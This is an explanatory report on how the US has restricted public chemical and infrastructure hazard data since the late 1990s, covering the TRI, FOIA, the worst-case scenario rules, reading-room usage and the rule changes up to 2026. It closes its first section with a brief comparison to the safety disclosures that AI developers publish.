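# US restrictions on public hazard information after 9/11 as a precedent for AI transparency

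## Right-to-know laws and the security case for withholding hazard data

Since the late 1990s the United States has withheld or delayed information about dangerous facilities and events that the public once had, or was due to get, on the ground that attackers could use it. The restrictions cover estimates of how far a release from a chemical plant would spread, documents about nuclear plants, engineering data on power grids and pipelines, and company reports of cyberattacks. The attacks of September 11, 2001 sped up a change that had already begun, so the common label "post-9/11 measures" is only partly right. Congress protected nuclear security details in 1980 and restricted the chemical data in 1999, while the rule that lets companies delay reports of cyberattacks dates from 2023.

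All of these restrictions limit the right to know, the principle that people exposed to a hazard are entitled to information about it. Congress wrote that principle into law for chemicals in 1986, after an accident in India.

### Bhopal and the Toxics Release Inventory

On the night of December 2, 1984, a pesticide plant owned by the American company Union Carbide leaked about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, over Bhopal, India. *EPCRA Milestones Through the Years (Text Version)*, a timeline from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), puts the death toll at 3,800. The Center for Effective Government's *Lessons of Bhopal* cites an Amnesty International estimate that the gas killed another 15,000 people over the following years. In August 1985, a Union Carbide plant at Institute, West Virginia, released a toxic cloud that sent more than a hundred residents to the hospital.

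Congress responded in October 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Under the Act, states set up local emergency planning committees, whose members include officials, firefighters, company representatives and members of the press. Firms must tell the committees which hazardous chemicals they hold and must report accidental releases. Residents may ask to see the committees' files.

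The Act also created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a national database of routine pollution. Each year, facilities in certain industries report how much of each chemical they released to air, water and land and how much they treated or recycled. More than 19,000 plants filed the first reports in July 1988. For 2023, according to EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis*, more than 21,000 facilities reported 34.6 billion pounds of chemical waste, a tenth of which they disposed of or released into the environment. The inventory leaves out cars and other mobile sources, as the EPA notes, and facilities that do not have to report.

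The TRI does not limit releases, so any effect it has on them comes through its readers. If an environmental group ranks the plants in a county and a newspaper prints the ranking, neighbors, customers, investors and local officials have a reason to ask about the plant at the top. Managers who expect this have a reason to lower their plant's figure first. When the EPA wrote rules on chemical accidents in 1996, it likewise relied partly on public access to companies' risk plans instead of dictating specific precautions. Joseph Davis, who writes on freedom of information for the Society of Environmental Journalists, goes further. In *The 9/11 Legacy* (2021), he describes the 1986 Act as an unspoken bargain in which Congress left chemical safety unregulated and industry accepted disclosure in return. An unspoken bargain is hard to document, and Congress did order accident-prevention rules in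 1990. But if disclosure stands in for some regulation, withdrawing it removes a safety measure as well as a source of information.

Reported releases fell 46% over the program's first 11 years, according to Beierle of the research institute Resources for the Future, a drop that surprised many people. EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure of Off-Site Consequence Analysis* (2000) puts the drop at 43% since 1988, while industrial production rose 28%.

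Some commenters on the Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), a rule on access to chemical accident data, attributed the drop in emissions to economics, technology and air-pollution regulation rather than disclosure. The EPA agreed that several factors played a part, but it had found that plants the press labeled the worst polluters cut their emissions significantly more than other plants did. It found the same gap among lower-emitting plants with bad press, which makes it less likely that the labeled plants improved only because they had been singled out after an unusually bad year. The commenters also doubted that publicity about a possible accident would work like publicity about pollution that has already happened, and the TRI figures can't be used to test that.

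Ease of access made a large difference to how much the public used the data. Residents asked the local committees for chemical records about 3,500 times a year, roughly once per committee, although about 560,000 facilities had to report to the committees. Scorecard, a website where the group Environmental Defense used TRI data to rank polluters, drew over half a million page views a month.

### FOIA and the two kinds of secret

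The government publishes the TRI unprompted, but people have to request most other federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966. As the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security* (2003) explains, anyone of any nationality may ask an agency for an existing record, and the agency must release it unless one of nine exemptions applies. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release the rest. Requesters can challenge a refusal in court, where the government bears the burden of justifying it. Since 1996 the Act has also covered electronic records, so a requester could in principle obtain a whole database and post it online.

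Three FOIA exemptions matter most for hazard data. Exemption 1 covers classified information, exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information.

Officials may classify a record only under a presidential order, and only if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Much of what the government withholds about dangerous facilities is unclassified. Agencies withhold it because a statute says to or because a company has a claim to confidentiality. Classifying it would often be impractical, since plant workers and fire departments need the information and few of them hold security clearances. It falls into a middle category between classified and public, where the test for secrecy depends on what Congress wrote for chemicals, reactors or power lines.

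### The security argument

Federal officials made the case for withholding hazard data most fully in 2000, after a 1999 law required them to weigh it against the benefits of disclosing data about chemical plants. They argued that weapons of mass destruction are hard to make or buy, and that blowing open a tank of toxic chemicals may look easier. The EPA and Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), the proposed access rule, observes that such tanks are widespread and often close to large populations. Nobody had yet carried out such an attack on US soil, but the authorities had twice in two years caught domestic groups plotting one, and foreign militaries and terrorist groups abroad had used explosives to cause chemical releases.

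An attacker would still have to choose a target. About 15,000 facilities had filed plans with the EPA, each estimating how far a release would travel, how many people lived within that distance and whether that area included schools or parks. With these estimates in one database, anybody could sort the facilities by the number of people in range. The Department of Justice (2000) called this "one-stop shopping" for targeting information. *Freedom of Information or Right to Terrorize?* (Logomasini, 2004), a paper from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, adds that the plans supply six of the nine items the Defense Department lists as critical to a successful attack on an industrial site.

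The internet would also have let a person in any country search the data anonymously, without leaving a record. Someone who has to telephone a local committee or visit an office reveals their voice or face, and the two agencies argued that criminals planning an attack usually avoid such contact.

Critics replied that much of this information was already public. Officials relied on what is now called the aggregation problem, the claim that individually harmless facts become useful to an attacker when gathered in one searchable place. President Clinton's 1998 directive had already asked officials to study the protection of "apparently innocuous information" that would be unwise to release in bulk, and courts have accepted a similar "mosaic" argument for business secrets under FOIA. The agencies conceded that a skilled person could work out the chemical estimates from public sources, but this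 would take considerable effort, and nobody had put a comprehensive collection online.

One commenter asked whether the government should also hide baseball schedules and stadium seating capacities. The agencies answered that those figures give only the size of a crowd, whereas the chemical data also gave the area and the kinds of buildings affected. They also said that a stadium is not itself a potential weapon, and that publication would help attackers immediately, while any pressure on firms to make their plants safer would take time to build.

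### The right-to-know reply

Accidents, unlike attacks, were common. The EPA found that facilities covered by its accident rules had about 1,900 serious accidents between mid-1994 and mid-1999. These accidents killed 33 people, injured 8,300, forced 221,000 to evacuate or shelter, and did more than $1 billion in direct damage to the facilities. One commenter accused the government of neglecting these "very real risks" in favor of "greatly exaggerated fears of the unknown."

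The Environmental Defense Fund's *Chemical Accident Data Can Help Make Communities Safer* argues that the data contain no instructions for causing an accident, and that disclosure encourages firms to reduce their hazards. A firm can store less on site, run its processes at lower pressure or switch to a less toxic chemical. Those changes also improve security, because bombing a plant does much less harm once its tank of toxic gas is gone. Secrecy protects the tank from attackers, but it also removes some of the pressure on the firm to replace it.

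Logomasini argues that worst-case estimates don't inform anyone, because they assume every safeguard fails and don't tell residents what to do in an emergency. She would have fire chiefs brief the public instead. The EPA partly agreed. It thought readers needed a facility's whole plan, and plans from similar facilities, to make sense of a consequence estimate, since the estimate leaves out how likely the accident is.

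The accident count does not settle the dispute, because 100,000 or more people live within range of some single plants, and even a slim chance of a successful attack could outweigh thirty-three deaths in five years. Comparing the two risks requires knowing how much publication raises the chance of an attack and how much it lowers the number of accidents, and nobody knew either figure. The Department of Justice and EPA admitted that they could not estimate the lives at stake under different approaches, and the case for restriction rested on expert judgment about trends in terrorism. Their argument about effort can also support publication. If reconstructing the data takes skill and patience, a determined attacker is more likely to do it than a mildly curious neighbor, and the EPA itself expected that the general public would not.

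### After September 2001

After the attacks, the government applied the security argument to much more than chemical plants. Many agencies removed material from their websites, according to EPOnline's *Seeking the Right Balance*, a 2004 trade-press editorial, and Davis recalls that the government restricted its public pipeline map almost immediately. In October 2001 Attorney General John Ashcroft told agencies that the Justice Department would defend any FOIA refusal that had a sound legal basis. The previous guidance, from 1993, had promised a defense only where an agency could foresee harm from release. In March 2002 the White House chief of staff directed every agency to protect sensitive information related to homeland security. The accompanying guidance let agencies classify previously unclassified records if nobody had officially made them public.

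Stephen Dycus, a national security specialist at Vermont Law School whom EPOnline quotes, accepted that some information was too dangerous to release. He wanted officials to make "a very precise decision" about what to withhold, and complained that their restrictions were too broad.

Section 214 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002 dealt instead with information that the government did not have. In 1997 a presidential commission had found that the owners of power, water and communications systems were reluctant to tell the government about the systems' weaknesses because they feared lawsuits, investigations and damage to their reputations. Industry groups said that the existing FOIA exemptions were too uncertain to rely on. Congress therefore offered companies protection from public disclosure in exchange for the information.

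Under the text now in the U.S. Code (2024), a firm that volunteers information about the security of critical infrastructure, and marks it with a short statement asking for protection, gets the following in return:

- FOIA does not apply to the submission.
- Neither the government nor anyone else may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the firm's consent, if the firm submitted it in good faith.
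- State and local governments that receive a copy may not release it under their own disclosure laws.
- A federal employee who knowingly discloses it without authority faces up to a year in prison, and dismissal.

The protection covers only what the firm hands over in this way. Regulators, journalists and litigants may still obtain the same facts lawfully elsewhere and use them. A firm also cannot meet a legal duty to report by volunteering the information instead.

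Industry had pressed for these terms. Public-interest groups argued that exemption 4 was already sufficient, because a federal appeals court had ruled in 1992 that agencies could withhold commercial information that a firm volunteered and did not customarily release. A Senate bill would have codified roughly that test, without the limit on lawsuits or the criminal penalties, and industry called it a workable compromise. Congress instead adopted the House's broader version in a hurried session after the November 2002 elections. The Department of Justice's *Homeland Security Law Contains New Exemption 3 Statute* (2003) acknowledges that members paid "relatively little" attention to the FOIA provisions.

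Logomasini, who defends the law, agrees with its critics that FOIA already protected most of this material. If so, the law's main changes were the limit on lawsuits, the override of state law and the penalties. OMB Watch, a group that campaigned for open government, objected that the Department of Homeland Security could not use a firm's submission to order the firm to fix the problem described in it. The public's loss is hard to measure, because firms might never have supplied the information otherwise. The early evidence of a security gain was poor. Logomasini cites a 2003 finding by Congress's auditors that companies were still withholding information because they feared its release.

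### AI developers' disclosures

The same conflict now arises over the safety disclosures of companies that build advanced AI. California requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Outsiders can use these frameworks to compare companies and press careless ones, much as they used the TRI. But details about what dangerous work a model can do and which safeguards failed in testing could help someone choose a model to misuse and get past its defenses. Developers may therefore redact some of what they publish, and readers cannot easily tell whether a redacted passage would have helped an attacker or embarrassed the company.

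## Chemical plants: the 1999–2000 rules on worst-case scenarios

Under rules that the EPA issued in 1996, a facility holding more than a set amount of a listed toxic or flammable chemical must file a risk management plan (RMP) with the agency. The plan covers the facility's serious accidents in the previous five years, its prevention measures and its emergency arrangements. The dispute over chemical plants concerned another part of the plan, the off-site consequence analysis (OCA), which contains the estimates that officials feared attackers would use. Congress had ordered the plans in 1990 and wanted the public to have them. By the time the first plans were due, in June 1999, law enforcement agencies were trying to keep the OCAs off the internet.

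### What an OCA contains

To prepare an OCA, a facility describes one or more hypothetical releases, including a worst case and less extreme "alternative" scenarios. For each, it reports the chemical, the amount released, the release rate and duration, and the assumed weather and terrain. It calculates the "distance to endpoint", which is how far the toxic cloud, blast or heat would travel before it no longer threatened serious short-term harm. It also estimates how many people live within that distance and notes any schools, parks or sensitive natural areas there.

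Plant operators can count passive safeguards, such as a wall around a tank, in the worst-case scenario, but they can count active ones, such as sprinklers or shutoff valves, only in the alternative scenarios. Logomasini's complaint that the worst case assumes every safeguard fails is therefore slightly overstated.

The Department of Justice and EPA define the area at risk, or "vulnerable zone", as a circle around the facility with the distance to endpoint as its radius. If a plant calculates that a toxic cloud could do serious harm up to 5 miles away, the circle covers π × 5², or about 78.5 square miles. If 1,000 people live in each square mile, the plant reports about 78,500 residents inside its zone.

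That figure counts everyone who lives in the circle, so it is not a forecast of casualties. The analysis uses a full circle because nobody knows the wind direction in advance, but the wind would carry the cloud from a single release in one direction. If the cloud spread across a 30-degree wedge, a twelfth of the circle, it would pass over about 6,500 people. Some of them would be indoors or would get away in time, and people near the outer edge would breathe much less gas than people next to the plant. The figure can also be too low, because it leaves out workers and shoppers who might be in the area on a weekday.

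The number of people counted as at risk depends heavily on the estimated distance. If the plant's model had given 10 miles instead of 5, the circle would have four times the area and, at the same density, would hold about 314,000 people. The two agencies warned that differences between OCAs may come from the models and assumptions that facilities chose. A ranking of plants by population at risk would therefore be rough for residents and attackers alike.

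### The FBI's objection and the 1999 Act

The EPA had designed the plans to be published online. The form was mostly check boxes and yes-or-no answers that a computer could compile into a database, and the agency kept the questions fairly general. For example, a facility names the kinds of safety devices it uses but not their location or number. An advisory subcommittee with members from industry, state and local government, universities and public-interest groups discussed how to publish the plans. According to the EPA, nearly all of the members recommended putting them online.

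The FBI and other law enforcement and intelligence agencies objected that people would be able to search the plans anonymously for targets. The EPA relented and posted the plans without their OCA sections. But FOIA might still have required it to give the whole OCA database to anyone who asked.

Facilities had to file their first plans by June 21, 1999. Two days later the Senate passed a bill to close the gap, and President Clinton signed the final version on August 5. The *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) exempted OCA data from FOIA for one year. The exemption would continue if the government issued rules on public access within that year. Otherwise it would end, along with a ban on disclosure by officials.

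The government had to base the rules on two assessments, one of the added risk of crime and terrorism from posting OCAs online and one of the incentives that disclosure gives firms to prevent accidents. The Act also set these terms:

- Within 180 days, most facilities had to hold a public meeting about their plan, including a summary of the OCA, and later certify to the FBI that they had done so. Small businesses could post a summary instead.
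- An official who willfully released the restricted material faced fines of up to $1 million a year, but not prison.
- The EPA had 180 days to set up a system for giving OCAs to qualified researchers, who could not pass them on.
- The Attorney General had to study how vulnerable the plants were to criminals and terrorists, with an interim report due in one year and a final report in three.

Congress restricted the documents more than the facts in them. The ban applied only to officials and to researchers who got the data from the government. It covered only the OCA sections of the plans, the EPA's database of those sections, and any state or national ranking drawn from them. A fire chief could still describe a plant's worst case at a public meeting. A company could publish its own analysis, and about 1,000 of the 15,000 facilities told the EPA that they had released theirs without restriction.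 The Act also did not restrict the executive summary, a prose overview at the front of each plan. Some facilities had put all their OCA figures there, while others had included few or none.

The FBI achieved its main aim of keeping a national OCA database off the internet. Some of the bill's supporters had wanted stricter limits. Logomasini writes in *Internet, EPA and Terrorism* that Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma had tried to keep the data off the internet altogether, but that a deal with the Clinton administration weakened his bill. She would have preferred a law that stopped anyone from posting the data online.

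The rules guaranteed that any member of the public could read paper copies of the scenarios for a limited number of facilities anywhere in the country. But right-to-know groups lost the searchable national data that would have let them rank plants by hazard, as they ranked polluters with the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI).

The Act removed propane dealers and many other sellers and users of flammable fuels from the program. This was industry's clearest gain, though it had little to do with terrorism, and it is the only change mentioned in the Act's official long title. Chemical firms kept control over what they published about themselves, and the Act did not require them to improve site security or store smaller quantities of chemicals. Several commenters later argued that the government should require such measures in return if the public was to lose information. The agencies replied that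 the Act dealt only with the distribution of information.

The study of plant security, the closest thing to compensation, came late. The Department of Justice missed the August 2000 deadline for its interim report, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Public Still At Risk of Chemical Plant Attack* (2002), so the agencies wrote the access rules without it. It is unclear whether Congress ever received the final report, which was due in August 2002. The agencies were also still devising the researchers' system in August 2000, six months after its deadline. The restriction on officials, by contrast, had taken effect on the day the president signed the Act.

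### The two assessments of 2000

Clinton assigned the risk assessment to the Department of Justice and the benefits assessment to the EPA. Both agencies finished in April 2000.

The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) concluded from trends in terrorism that the risk of an attempt to cause a chemical release was "both real and credible". To judge which parts of an OCA would help an attacker, the department sorted them into three groups. The first described the consequences of a release, such as the distance and the number of residents. The second gave a rough idea of how to cause one, including the chemical, the quantity and the scenario. The third covered the plant's safeguards, which the department thought least useful to an attacker.

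One commenter objected that the department had shown only that OCAs would help a terrorist, when Congress had asked how much posting them would increase the risk. The agencies answered that posting helpful information would increase the risk if attackers could not easily get it elsewhere. This is a reasonable argument that the risk would rise, but it doesn't show by how much.

Other critics said that the facilities' public meetings had already released the data. The agencies thought this unimportant, because the meetings happened once and firms had to present only a summary, in any form. Some commenters thought the department had instead understated the danger, since people could copy OCAs by hand and post their notes. The department had considered this and judged it a smaller risk, because copying thousands of analyses would take a lot of work and readers would trust handwritten notes less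 than an official document.

Almost nobody outside government had seen the OCAs, so the EPA could not observe what people did with them. It looked instead at what had happened when the public received similar information, and relied most heavily on the TRI.

The EPA found a link between bad press and falling emissions. Its search of newspapers, magazines and trade journals found seven companies that were repeatedly named among the country's worst polluters. From 1990 to 1996, these companies cut their reported emissions by 65% (3M) to 95% (Inland Steel), compared with 43% for all companies. The EPA also matched nine plants that had received bad press in their own states with plants that had not, but that were in the same region and industry and emitted the same chemicals. Only the criticized plants cut their emissions after the coverage.

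The matched plants are the better evidence, because a general change in technology or regulation should have affected both plants in a pair. But there were only nine pairs, and the EPA called the study informal. The comparison for the seven companies may use two different periods, because its benchmark of 43% is the same figure that the EPA gives elsewhere for 1988 to 1997. Some of the overall fall in emissions also came from changes in how firms estimated them.

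Emissions are not accidents, so the EPA looked at reports of sudden releases in Massachusetts, Connecticut, Virginia and New Jersey. Releases of hazardous substances from fixed facilities had fallen 60% from their peak in 1992. Oil spills and transportation accidents, which were subject to much less public disclosure, showed no clear trend. The EPA took the difference as a sign that public scrutiny had made facilities more careful.

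The second group is a rough control, but the two groups differed in more than scrutiny. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had issued a safety standard for many plants that handle dangerous chemicals. Measuring a fall from the worst year also makes it look larger. Elsewhere in the same assessment, the EPA reports that serious accidents stayed fairly constant from 1994 to 1999 in the industries that had the most of them. Disclosure may have reduced minor releases more than serious ones, or the four states may have been unusual.

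The Blue Plains wastewater plant in Washington, DC, had voluntarily described an accident scenario in its executive summary. In late 1999 *The Washington Post* used the scenario in a series of articles about the plant's chlorine and sulfur dioxide and the apparent problems with its safeguards. The plant's owner improved security and decided to replace its chlorine a year and a half earlier than planned. The government was now restricting this kind of information, which had contributed to a change that would protect residents from both accidents and attacks. The change can't be attributed to the scenario alone, because the articles also covered the plant's safety problems.

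In Delaware and Nevada, some facilities switched chemicals or cut their stocks to avoid having to file a federal plan. Both states already had similar accident rules, but the public could see a facility's file only by requesting it. The EPA reasoned that these firms had already paid most of the costs of compliance, so publicity was the main new burden. The agency doesn't say how many facilities made these changes. Because the firms were avoiding publication of the whole plan, not just the OCA, their response doesn't show how much the OCA mattered.

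The EPA concluded that disclosure would probably bring a "significant reduction" in the number and severity of accidents. Neither the EPA nor the Department of Justice quantified its conclusion, and several commenters called this a fundamental flaw. The agencies said that they had had little time and that nobody could measure the effects of publishing the OCAs because they were not yet public. They also said that the RMP program was a year old, that terrorism was changing, and that there was no clear basis for estimating the probability of an accident or an attack at a plant. They added that they did not need numbers to decide how to distribute the data.

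The practical obstacles were real, but the last claim is weak. Congress had told the government to minimize the combined risk from accidents and attacks, which required comparing the two.

### The rule of August 4, 2000

The agencies proposed a rule in April, received 68 comments and issued the final version one day before the FOIA exemption would have run out. The final rule let people see OCAs in person, a few at a time, while preventing anyone from collecting them all.

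A resident worried about a nearby plant could start with the Vulnerable Zone Indicator System, an online address checker. The resident submitted an address and received an email, usually within two working days, saying whether the address might be inside the vulnerable zone of at least one facility. The email did not name the facility or the chemical. Some commenters thought this would alarm people without telling them what to do, but the agencies did not want anonymous users to learn the names and instead told users where to ask.

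The next step was a reading room. The rule required at least 50 of them in federal buildings around the country, and the government set up 55. Most were open by appointment, during office hours. A visitor had to go through the following steps:

1. Call a central office at least three days ahead, if the reading room did not keep the data on site, and name the facilities of interest.
2. Show a government photo ID.
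3. Sign a sheet, which the reading room would keep for three years and which law enforcement could use in an investigation.
4. Certify that they had not seen OCAs for more than 10 facilities that month. A false statement could be a crime.
5. Read the paper copy and take handwritten notes, but not copy it by machine or take it away.

The limit of 10 applied to facilities anywhere in the country. Visitors could also see the OCA of every facility in or affecting the area where they lived or worked, if they brought proof such as a pay stub. The agencies added this local access after commenters pointed out that some communities had more than 10 plants. Of the counties with any covered facilities, 82% had 10 or fewer.

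At the limit of 10 facilities a month, one person would need 125 years to read all 15,000 OCAs, and 125 people would need a year. This made the limit a serious obstacle to rebuilding the database. It would hardly slow an attacker who had already chosen a few plants, so the agencies relied on the ID check to deal with such attackers. They rejected sending copies by mail because an attacker could invent an address and anyone could scan the pages.

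State and local agencies could also offer access, but did not have to. Local agencies could show people the OCAs for facilities in or affecting their area without checking identification or keeping records. The EPA hoped they would, because residents could then talk to the officials who would handle an accident. Many agencies were reluctant. A national organization of fire officials strongly opposed the suggestion that fire departments provide access, and several local committees said they had not even requested the data because they feared prosecution. The law punished only officials who knowingly broke it, but the EPA had already noticed this "chilling effect".

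Finally, the rule put the less sensitive parts of each OCA online, including the wind speed, the terrain, the physical state of the chemical, the computer model and the plant's safeguards. The name of the chemical, the quantity, the distance and the number of residents stayed offline. Several commenters said that the published items meant little without the others. That seems right, since a reader could learn the wind speed the plant had assumed but not which chemical would be released. The agencies thought the information about safeguards would still help people compare plants and question their managers.

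The most telling criticism drew on the EPA's own assessment, which had found that the public rarely uses information it has to request on paper. The agencies had now put the most important information on paper, and commenters called this "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a rule that does not follow from the evidence. The agencies replied that people would use the reading rooms more than they had used the local committees' files, because the EPA's website would advertise the rooms and explain how to get access, there would be more places to go, and OCAs were easier to understand than lists of chemicals.

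Critics had argued that secrecy would make plants complacent and would stop the public from judging whether the EPA's program worked. The agencies answered that anyone could still read the rest of each plan, including the plant's accident history and prevention measures, in RMP*Info, the EPA's online database.

### Removals after September 2001

That arrangement lasted about a year. Soon after the September 11 attacks, the EPA took RMP*Info off its public website. Readers lost online access to the accident histories, prevention programs and executive summaries, which the government had considered safe to publish in 2000. The address checker continued, but people who learned a plant's name from it could no longer look up the plant in the EPA's online database.

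The removal went further than the 1999 Act, which had exempted only OCA data from FOIA. Outside groups could still request the rest of the plans and publish them on their own websites.

### How much the public used the system

The EPA has to justify its paperwork to the White House budget office every few years, and its filings show how many people used the system. In 2000 the agencies expected 20,000 people a year to use the address checker and, by the third year, 1,000 local committees to offer access to OCAs.

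Actual use was far lower. EPA's 2006 *Statement Supporting the Renewal of Information Collection* reports roughly 1,245 address inquiries in 2004. In the previous three years, no more than ten local committees had asked for the data. The few agencies that offered access said they hardly ever had a visitor. EPA's 2016 statement of the same title reports 40 committee requests in three years and roughly 260 inquiries a year to the address checker.

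Counts of visits to the federal reading rooms come from EPA's 2022 statement and a 2025 EPA filing, *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*.

| Period | Visits to federal reading rooms |
|---|---|
| Three years before 2016 | 227 |
| 2016–2018 | 76 |
| 2019–2021 | about 30 |
| 2022–2024 | 36 |

There is no reliable figure for the early years, and the 2006 statement has only contradictory forecasts of visitors. The later counts are probably somewhat low. For 2019–2021, the count is 36 visits, but the replies from individual EPA offices add up to nearly 40, and the EPA seems to have had no figures for the reading rooms that the Department of Justice runs. The pandemic also closed or disrupted some rooms in that period. Even so, 36 visits is an average of one a month for the whole country.

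Before its 2022 filing, the EPA contacted only a few of the 52 state offices and about 3,000 local committees. None had recorded a visit, but local agencies do not have to keep records of visitors. The answers suggest very low use but do not prove that nobody came.

The EPA says people no longer need the reading rooms because a private Right-to-Know website republishes data from the plans. This may explain some of the recent decline, but not why local agencies already had hardly any visitors in 2006, long before the EPA began to mention the website in these filings. The website is also an imperfect substitute because the OCA sections are exempt from FOIA. A site that depends on records released by the government would have only the rest of each plan and any OCA figures the facility chose to include in its executive summary.

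Another possibility is that few people were interested. Very few came to the public meetings that the 1999 Act required, even where they had received individual invitations. New Jersey had run its own accident-prevention program since 1988, and by 2000 fewer than ten people or organizations had asked to see a facility's file. The address checker also attracted few users, though it required no travel or identification. But it offered them little, since it did not name the plant.

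The period when the plans were online provides better evidence of interest. Between July 1999 and January 2000, RMP*Info recorded more than 155,000 page views, or about 23,000 a month, even though it left out the OCAs. One person can view many pages, and some of the readers must have been consultants or officials, but that can't explain the difference between 23,000 page views and one visit a month. People may have wanted information they could get in a few minutes at home.

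In fiscal years 2019 and 2020, visitors to the EPA's headquarters made 22 visits and asked for 211 OCAs, an average of 9.6 per visit against a limit of 10. They usually stayed for two or three hours, and the staff shredded the copies afterwards. These visitors seem more like researchers comparing plants than neighbors checking on one, and the limit may have stopped them from seeing more. Visitors to the regional offices generally asked for fewer OCAs.

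Because the government never put the full OCAs online, nobody can say how many people would have read them or whether plants would have become safer. But the EPA had predicted in 2000 that people would make little use of paper records, citing the low use of older files as a warning, and people used the reading rooms even less than those files. Access on these terms could not put much pressure on 15,000 facilities. The visitor counts don't measure the security gain, since an attacker deterred by the ID check would not have signed in.

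## Chemical plants: the dispute over hazard data since 2001

For about two decades after the EPA took RMP*Info offline in 2001, the public got the risk management plans (RMPs) mainly through outside groups, and the plans came without their off-site consequence analyses (OCAs).

Even that took a lawsuit. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the EPA refused OMB Watch's request for the plans by calling them "internal agency rules", although private companies had written them. OMB Watch appealed, waited two years without an answer and sued. The EPA released the plans 30 days later without explanation. RTK.net, a website OMB Watch supported, published them. After the site closed, the *Houston Chronicle* kept a copy online, but the Society of Environmental Journalists notes that nobody has updated it since April 2018.

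### The anti-terrorism standards

The 1999 Act had restricted information without requiring plants to improve their security. In 2006, Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security power to regulate security at high-risk chemical sites. The resulting program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, had its own secrecy category, Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information, which covered a site's assessment of its weak points, its security plan and the department's decisions about both. Only people with a need to know could see these documents, and there was no reading room for the public.

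The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the program. More than 45,000 facilities filled in the screening survey, and CISA was regulating 3,242 of them as high-risk when the program ended. About 150 inspectors checked the sites. These figures come from a Heritage Foundation comment (2026) by two former CISA officials, Bridget Bean, who was acting director in early 2025, and Trevar Kolodny, who was an analyst in the chemical security office. CISA also screened staff and unescorted visitors, and Bean and Kolodny write that it regularly found people with terrorist ties seeking access to restricted areas.

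This bargain differed from the one in 1999. Companies accepted inspections and security requirements, and the government kept their security plans secret. The public lost little information it had previously had, because the program itself created most of the documents, but outsiders could not judge whether the plans were any good. In July 2023 Congress let the program's legal authority lapse. CISA could no longer require security plans, inspect sites or screen visitors, and could offer only a voluntary program, ChemLock, instead. The restrictions on OCAs have no expiry date and stayed in force.

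### The explosion at West, Texas

On April 17, 2013, a fire at a fertilizer distributor in West, Texas, set off the ammonium nitrate stored there. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders.

The plant had filed an RMP for its ammonia, a toxic gas on the EPA's list of regulated chemicals. Ammonium nitrate, a solid fertilizer that can explode in a fire, was not on the list. A firefighter who had read the entire plan, including the restricted OCA, would have learned about a possible gas leak but not about the risk of an explosion, so publishing the plan would not have helped.

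The anti-terrorism standards did cover ammonium nitrate, but the company had not registered with the Department of Homeland Security. It had, however, reported the chemical to Texas officials under the 1986 right-to-know law. The government therefore had the information, but officials and the company did not use it properly. Secrecy under the 1999 Act did not cause either of the main federal failures, which were that the EPA's list omitted ammonium nitrate and that Homeland Security had not noticed the company. The EPA has since rewritten its accident rules several times without adding ammonium nitrate to the list.

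Advocates of disclosure often cite West anyway. Chernila and Pacenza (2026) do so in *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research*, written on behalf of the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), a network that archives government data. They also cite a 2018 refinery explosion in Superior, Wisconsin, where federal investigators found poor maintenance, inadequate training and unclear instructions. Both cases support stronger safety rules, but neither shows that residents or responders were harmed because a plan was offline.

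Chernila and Pacenza's third example is more relevant. The EPA had already taken its public database of plans offline when a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, exploded in March 2026, and they write that the removal left neighbors and first responders without essential information. But state and local officials can get the plans without a public website, and the comment links to a copy of the refinery's plan in EDGI's archive. Chernila and Pacenza do not identify a responder who lacked the plan or a decision it would have changed.

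### Three rules in seven years

In August 2013, a few months after the explosion, President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety and security. The review led to a rule in January 2017 that gave the public a new way to get hazard information, directly from the plant. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the agency's latest proposal, describes how the policy then changed with each administration.

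| Rule | Who could ask a plant for information | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Anyone | The plant had to answer within 45 days and hold a public meeting within 90 days of a reportable accident |
| 2019 | Nobody | The EPA repealed the right to ask but kept the public meeting |
| 2024 | People who live, work or spend significant time within six miles | The plant had to answer within 45 days, provide translations and keep records of requests for five years |

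None of these rules expanded public access to the OCAs. The information available under the rules included the names of a plant's regulated chemicals, their safety data sheets (standard descriptions of a chemical's dangers and handling), and the plant's accident history and emergency arrangements.

The EPA justified the 2017 rule partly with two studies suggesting that information about local chemical stocks makes property prices more accurate and helps communities allocate emergency resources. In 2019 it decided that it had "underweighted security concerns". It relied on the Justice Department's 2000 assessment, although that had been about offsite consequence analyses, and argued that combining scattered public facts could give a fuller picture of a plant's vulnerabilities.

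The 2024 rule was a form of tiered access, in which different readers get different amounts of information. The EPA set the limit at six miles because 90% of the worst-case distances for toxic chemicals are no longer than that. The limit therefore excluded some people within reach of the longest 10%. Plants also had to tell residents, on request, why they had declined certain safety recommendations. Plants had until May 2027 to comply with the access rules, so the duty to answer requests had not yet begun when the EPA proposed to repeal those rules in 2026.

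### The online data tool

Around the time of the 2024 rule, the EPA put most of the non-OCA data back online in its RMP Public Data Tool, although no regulation required it to. The agency had acknowledged in 2022 that it was restricting the whole database when the law restricted only the OCAs. It also noted that FOIA requires agencies to post records electronically once people have requested them three times, if further requests are likely.

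The tool had a map and let residents search for nearby facilities by zip code, according to Coming Clean's *The Trump administration is deleting government data* (2026). It named the facilities, unlike the address checker the government had offered since 2000, and required no appointment or identification, unlike the reading rooms. Bean and Kolodny report that the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security objected on security grounds while the 2024 rule was under review, and that the EPA largely dismissed their objections.

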